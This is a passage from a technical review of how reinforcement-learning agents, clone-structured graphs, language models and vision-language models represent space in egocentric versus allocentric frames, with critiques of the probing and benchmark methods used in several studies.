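The subordinate's position doesn't affect what the dominant can see, so centring the view on the subordinate only adds variation. Centring it on the dominant would probably work best for this judgement, but Labash and colleagues didn't try that.

They then trained the subordinate to find the food or avoid it, with each combination of egocentric and allocentric vision and actions. Only the fully egocentric agent learned the task well within 20 million steps.

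| Vision | Actions | What the agent needs to know to approach the food | Learned well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Egocentric | Where the food is in its view | Yes |
| Egocentric | Allocentric | Where the food is in its view, and its own heading | No |
| Allocentric | Egocentric | The food's position, its own position and its own heading | No |
| Allocentric | Allocentric | The food's position and its own position | No |

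The fully egocentric agent ate the food in 93.4% of the trials in which it should have, and avoided it in 99.3% of the others. The results for the other combinations are harder to compare, because the paper gives two different success rates, 78% and 33%, for agents with allocentric vision and actions.

In the second row, the agent's input didn't include its heading. The agent always started facing east and then faced whichever way it moved, so it could have learned to keep track of its heading in memory. In the fourth row, the input contained all the necessary information, and the agent only had to compare two positions. Its failure therefore looks like slow learning, similar to the Atari transformer's trouble with absolute coordinates.

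The advantage reversed in navigation because the subordinate's position relative to the food matters for every move. Labash and colleagues also point out that the food was always in the subordinate's view, so a map added little information. Their result might not hold when the food is behind a wall or in another room.

### Signs of the frame inside

The Atari shift test also gives some evidence about which frame the networks use. If an agent given absolute coordinates had learned to subtract the player's position and used only the result, shifting the scene wouldn't have affected it. But the MLP's average in Boxing fell from 93 to 18, and the transformer's average in Breakout fell from 323 to 98. This suggests that the agents played well without fully converting to relative coordinates. However, a shift can also produce coordinates outside the training range, where a subtraction learned only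 approximately might fail.

An agent given an egocentric view may still learn an allocentric strategy. In one of Ye and colleagues' games, the player had to collect a key and reach a door, which were both always on the left in training and on the right in testing. Agents learned simply to go left, even with the rotated and cropped view, which should have given them no way of telling where left was. Ye and colleagues concluded that the agents were reading their orientation in the room from the pixels of the player's own image, which rotated with the view. When the researchers replaced that image with a plain square, performance improved in every experiment.

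Labash and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of their networks to detect whether the dominant could see the food, and the probes worked for three of the four kinds of agent. But whether the dominant can see the food doesn't depend on the reference frame, so the probes can't show which frame the networks used.

### Clone-structured graphs

In *Space is a latent sequence*, Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) changed the input's frame and examined the resulting code directly. Their model, the clone-structured causal graph, learns from sequences of actions and observations, with no information about location. It is a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states follow one another with certain probabilities and produce the observations. Each state produces exactly one observation, but many states, called clones, can produce the same observation in different contexts.

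Take a corridor with four squares coloured red, grey, grey and blue. A grey square by itself doesn't tell the agent where it is. The model can learn one grey clone that follows a step right from red and another that follows a step right from the first grey clone. It can then predict that a further step right leads to blue. After each action a and observation x, it updates the probability of being in each state:

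new probability of state j ∝ Σᵢ P(j | i, a) × old probability of state i

The sum runs over all previous states i, and the model sets the result to zero for any state j that isn't a clone of x. Training adjusts the transition probabilities P to make the observed sequences as likely as possible.

Raju and colleagues trained the model twice on the same 7-by-7 room, with 50,000 steps and 50 available clones per observation each time. In the allocentric version, the agent moved up, down, left or right and observed only the colour of its square. In the egocentric version, it moved forward or turned 90° left or right, and observed a 4-by-3 patch of squares that depended on its heading.

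| Input and actions | Distinct observations | States learned per square | States in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocentric | 9 | 1 | 49 |
| Egocentric | 117 | 4, one per heading | 196 |

The input therefore affected the code, but egocentric input didn't make it purely egocentric. The model separated identical views seen in different places, so each state identified a square and a heading in the room. A purely egocentric code might have merged those views, leaving 117 states, one for each distinct view. Like the Spatial Memory Pipeline, the model learned a world-fixed code without receiving world coordinates.

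The task requires the four states per square, so they don't reflect a preference for one frame over the other. The square that "forward" leads to depends on the heading, so a state without a heading couldn't predict what comes next. Each clone also belongs to a single observation, so headings with different views can't share a state. A neural network has no such restriction and could represent position and heading in separate units.

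The model can distinguish two places only if its experience of them differs. Raju and colleagues trained it on two identical rooms joined by a corridor, and the same clones became active at corresponding places in both. When they rotated one room by 180° and placed it against the other, the clones' fields still repeated, although rats' place cells stop repeating in such a layout. The egocentric sequences were the same in both rooms, and the model had no directional input to tell them apart. When the researchers added a head direction signal, each clone had a field in only one room, as in rats.

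## Language and vision-language models

Like the clone-structured graph, a language model learns from sequences, usually of text and sometimes of images. A prompt can present a space as coordinates, a prose description, commands for a robot, or a video filmed by someone walking through a room. Some researchers study how these models handle space by decoding their activations, and others by scoring their answers to questions. The two methods can give different results for the same model because its activations can contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

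### Programs that steer a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The commands move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up markers. Each training text showed five grids before and after the program ran, without the steps in between, followed by the program itself. After training, the transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of before-and-after grids.

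To test whether the network tracked the robot while writing commands, Jin and Rinard averaged the network's activations over all layers and trained probes to predict three facts about the robot after each command. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for a linear probe and a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers.

| Fact | Frame of the label | Linear, after 1 command | Linear, after 8 | Nonlinear, after 1 command | Nonlinear, after 8 |
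|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction the robot faces | Allocentric | 46.7 | 51.7 | 89.1 | 75.0 |
| Offset from the starting square | Allocentric, if measured along the grid | 85.0 | 57.1 | 93.3 | 62.9 |
| Whether an obstacle is directly ahead | Egocentric | 73.7 | 76.0 | 79.5 | 80.2 |

These scores don't show whether the network encodes one frame better than the other, because each fact has a label in only one frame and some facts are easier to guess than others. If the five commands are equally common, the first command leaves the robot on its starting square at least 80% of the time, so 85.0% is only slightly better than always guessing that it hasn't moved. A fairer comparison would label the same fact in both frames. One probe would predict the robot's offset from its starting square in grid directions, and another would predict where the starting square lies relative to the robot's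 heading, which is the vector an egocentric path integrator would store.

The robot's direction is much easier to decode with the nonlinear probe than with the linear one, as disc colour was in OthelloGPT. This may be because the robot can start facing a different direction in each of the five grids, but the program turns it by the same amount in all of them. The network could do less computation by tracking that shared turn and storing the five starting directions separately, which would leave the probe to combine them. But this can't be the whole explanation. If all commands are equally common, the robot still faces its starting direction 60% of the time after one command, so a linear probe that could read the starting direction should have scored at least 60%, but the linear probe scored only 46.7%.

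A nonlinear probe might also compute the robot's state from a list of commands stored in the activations. Jin and Rinard swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right" and trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new rules. If the activations only listed the commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. They did worse, so the network does at least some of the tracking itself. Averaged over the three facts, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 57.3% and the nonlinear probe's from 82.3% to 80.6%. With a more thorough reshuffling of the commands' meanings, the scores were 53.1% and 76.1%.

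This control changes the probe's labels but not the activations, so it can't show that the network uses the robot's state to choose the next command. Probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose together in the second half of training, but training could improve both without one depending on the other.

### Units in a text grid world

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had a general-purpose language model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, guide an agent to a goal on a 5-by-5 grid by answering "up", "down", "left" or "right". Martorell described each position in six formats: two with coordinates, two that laid out the grid in characters or words, and two in prose. The model reached the goal in 66% of trials with the best coordinate format but in only 30% with the best of the other four.

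The agent has no heading and its moves are fixed to the grid, so the task never requires a heading-relative code. The task could still show whether the model encodes the agent's position in the grid or the world-aligned vector from the agent to the goal. Martorell found 448 single units whose activity correlated with the agent's horizontal position in all six formats, 258 for its vertical position and 373 for whether it was at the edge. No unit responded selectively to one particular square in every format, as a place cell might.

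The position units may not encode position. An agent in the leftmost column can never have the goal to its left, so the agent's column and the goal's offset from it are related. If the agent and the goal are placed independently at random, the correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71. A unit that encodes only how far right the goal lies would therefore appear to encode the agent's column. The exact correlation in Martorell's data will differ, because the agent started at least two steps from the goal and then moved. Fitting both variables in one model could separate them, and so could shifting the agent and the goal together by one column, which changes the agent's position but not the goal's offset.

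Martorell reports no units tuned to the goal's position, and examined the goal only with a linear regression that predicted the agent's and goal's squares from all the units in a layer. When trained and tested on the same prompt format, this regression outperformed a version trained on shuffled labels at every layer. When it was tested on a different format, its accuracy dropped sharply, and even in the last layer it did not significantly outperform the shuffled version. Most of the decodable information was therefore specific to the format. Some of it may reflect the prompt's wording, since a prompt with coordinates already contains the answer.

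Another 286 units correlated with whether the model's chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal, compared with 12 expected by chance. These units don't help identify the reference frame, because a move that shortens the distance does so in any coordinates. They might also track how confident the model is in its move.

The model succeeded in 55% of trials when Martorell silenced all 286 units, and in 59% without the change. With 100 trials each, this difference could easily be chance. When the position units were silenced, the model succeeded in 62% of trials. The model may still use the agent's position, which it can get from other units. Silencing every unit that correlated with correct moves in one coordinate format reveals little, because these made up 59.7% of all units and the model stopped giving coherent answers without them.

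### What "to the left of the car" means

In "the ball is to the left of the car", "left" can mean the viewer's left, the car's own left or the left of someone else in the scene. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* tested which of these three meanings nine vision-language models adopt. In computer-generated images, a ball circled a car, a horse, a chair or another object with a clear front, in steps of 10°. A person stood in the scene facing right. For each image, the researchers asked the model whether the ball was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the object, and recorded the probability the model gave to "yes".

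They compared these probabilities with an ideal curve for each frame. The curve is highest when the ball lies exactly in the named direction and lowest when it lies opposite. The table shows the average error for four of the models. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and random answers score about 46.

| Model | Viewer's frame | Object's frame | Other person's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 15.8 | 54.3 | 51.4 |
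| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.8 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 |

Six of the nine models clearly preferred the viewer's frame, as English speakers usually do, and the other three had no clear preference. GPT-4o's preference came mainly from its answers about "left" and "right". Its answers about "behind" fitted the object's frame slightly better.

The models couldn't switch frames on request. GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time when the question began "From the camera's viewpoint". Its average over all three viewpoints was 60.3%, so it averaged only about 51% on the other two. The researchers suggest that internet captions mostly describe pictures as they look on a screen, so training data rarely includes other viewpoints.

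Even within the viewer's frame, languages differ in how they apply the viewer's axes to an object with no front of its own, such as a ball.

| Convention | Second ball is between the viewer and the first | Second ball is on the viewer's left of the first |
|---|---|---|
| English | In front | Left |
| Tamil | In front | Right |
| Hausa | Behind | Left |

The researchers used machine translation to ask GPT-4o the questions in 109 languages. Its answers in Tamil and Hausa fitted the English convention best. In Tamil, the error was 40.4 for the English convention and 55.2 for the one Tamil speakers prefer. Hausa speakers sometimes accept the English convention, so they would not consider every such answer wrong.

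All these results concern how the models interpret words. A model with an accurate map of the scene could still answer from the viewer's perspective because English speakers usually use "left" that way. The test also omitted compass directions because they cause little ambiguity, so it can't show whether the models could use axes fixed to the world.

### Questions about rooms seen on video

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark that more directly tests whether a model can combine first-person views into a layout. It has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. Some ask for the size of a room or the distance between two objects, and others ask which way an object lies from a given standpoint or how to get from one place to another. On a sample of 400 questions, people averaged 79%, while the best of 15 models, Google's Gemini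 1.5 Pro, scored 33 points lower. Like the frame-of-reference scores, these figures describe models available in 2024 and don't show what current models can do.

Yang and colleagues asked Gemini to explain 163 of its wrong answers and sorted the explanations by hand. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning. In one video, the camera pans right from the edge of a bed to a window. Asked about a route from the door to the bed and then to the window, Gemini said to turn right, as the camera had, but someone coming from the door would have to turn left.

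This is a convincing example of an egocentric answer to a question that needs a layout. But the 71% also includes ordinary mistakes about distance, direction and size, so it does not measure how common such errors are. Even the narrower category of egocentric-allocentric errors includes both wrong layouts and failures to take the right viewpoint within a correct layout. A model's explanation of an answer also may not describe how the model produced it.

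Yang and colleagues also asked Gemini to mark the objects from each video on a 10-by-10 map. They counted the distance between two objects as correct if it was within one square of the true distance. Gemini got 64% of the distances between neighbouring objects right but did much worse on objects further apart. They concluded that it forms a series of local models rather than a single unified one.

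The scoring makes this hard to establish. If a map stretched every distance by 25%, objects three squares apart would be off by 0.75 squares and count as correct, while objects six squares apart would be off by 1.5 and count as wrong. A single, consistent map could therefore produce the same decline. A mirror image of the room would also receive a perfect score, even though it swaps left and right.

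### Missing maps and unused ones

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why a wrong answer doesn't imply that the model lacks a layout. Gemini scored 46% on questions that compared distances, 56% when it drew a map first, and 66% when the researchers gave it the correct map, or 78% with a finer grid. Some of the remaining errors may come from rounding positions to whole squares. But even with an accurate allocentric layout in its prompt, Gemini missed more than a fifth of the questions, so a model with an equally good layout in its activations could presumably miss them too.

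The way a model turns its activations into words can also hide what it has encoded. In the frame-of-reference test, a model called GLaMM scored 47.2% on questions about the camera's viewpoint. Answering "yes" every time would give the same score, because "yes" is correct for 17 of the 36 positions around the object. GLaMM's answers alone would therefore suggest that it couldn't distinguish left from right, but its probability of "yes" rose and fell with the ball's direction, with an error of only 23.3.

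Bui, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Meets Space*, argue that relying on pre-trained models limits the development of an internal representation that can shift between egocentric and allocentric views. Testing that claim requires measuring activations in both frames. Jin and Rinard, and separately Martorell, decoded activations but didn't train both an egocentric and an allocentric probe for the same fact. The two studies of vision-language models measured only outputs. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tests language models on grid mazes but leaves probing to future work.

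Video would suit a transfer test because the camera turns. A researcher could train probes with viewer-centred and world-centred labels on moments before a turn, then test them on moments after it.

The probes should focus on objects that are no longer in view. While an object is visible, its position in the image gives its direction from the camera, so even an untrained network might pass a test for viewer-centred coding. Once the object is out of view, a probe can recover its location only if the model has kept it in some form. If a probe still worked after the camera turned away, the researcher could edit the representation it had found and check whether the model changes its answer about which way to turn to face the object.
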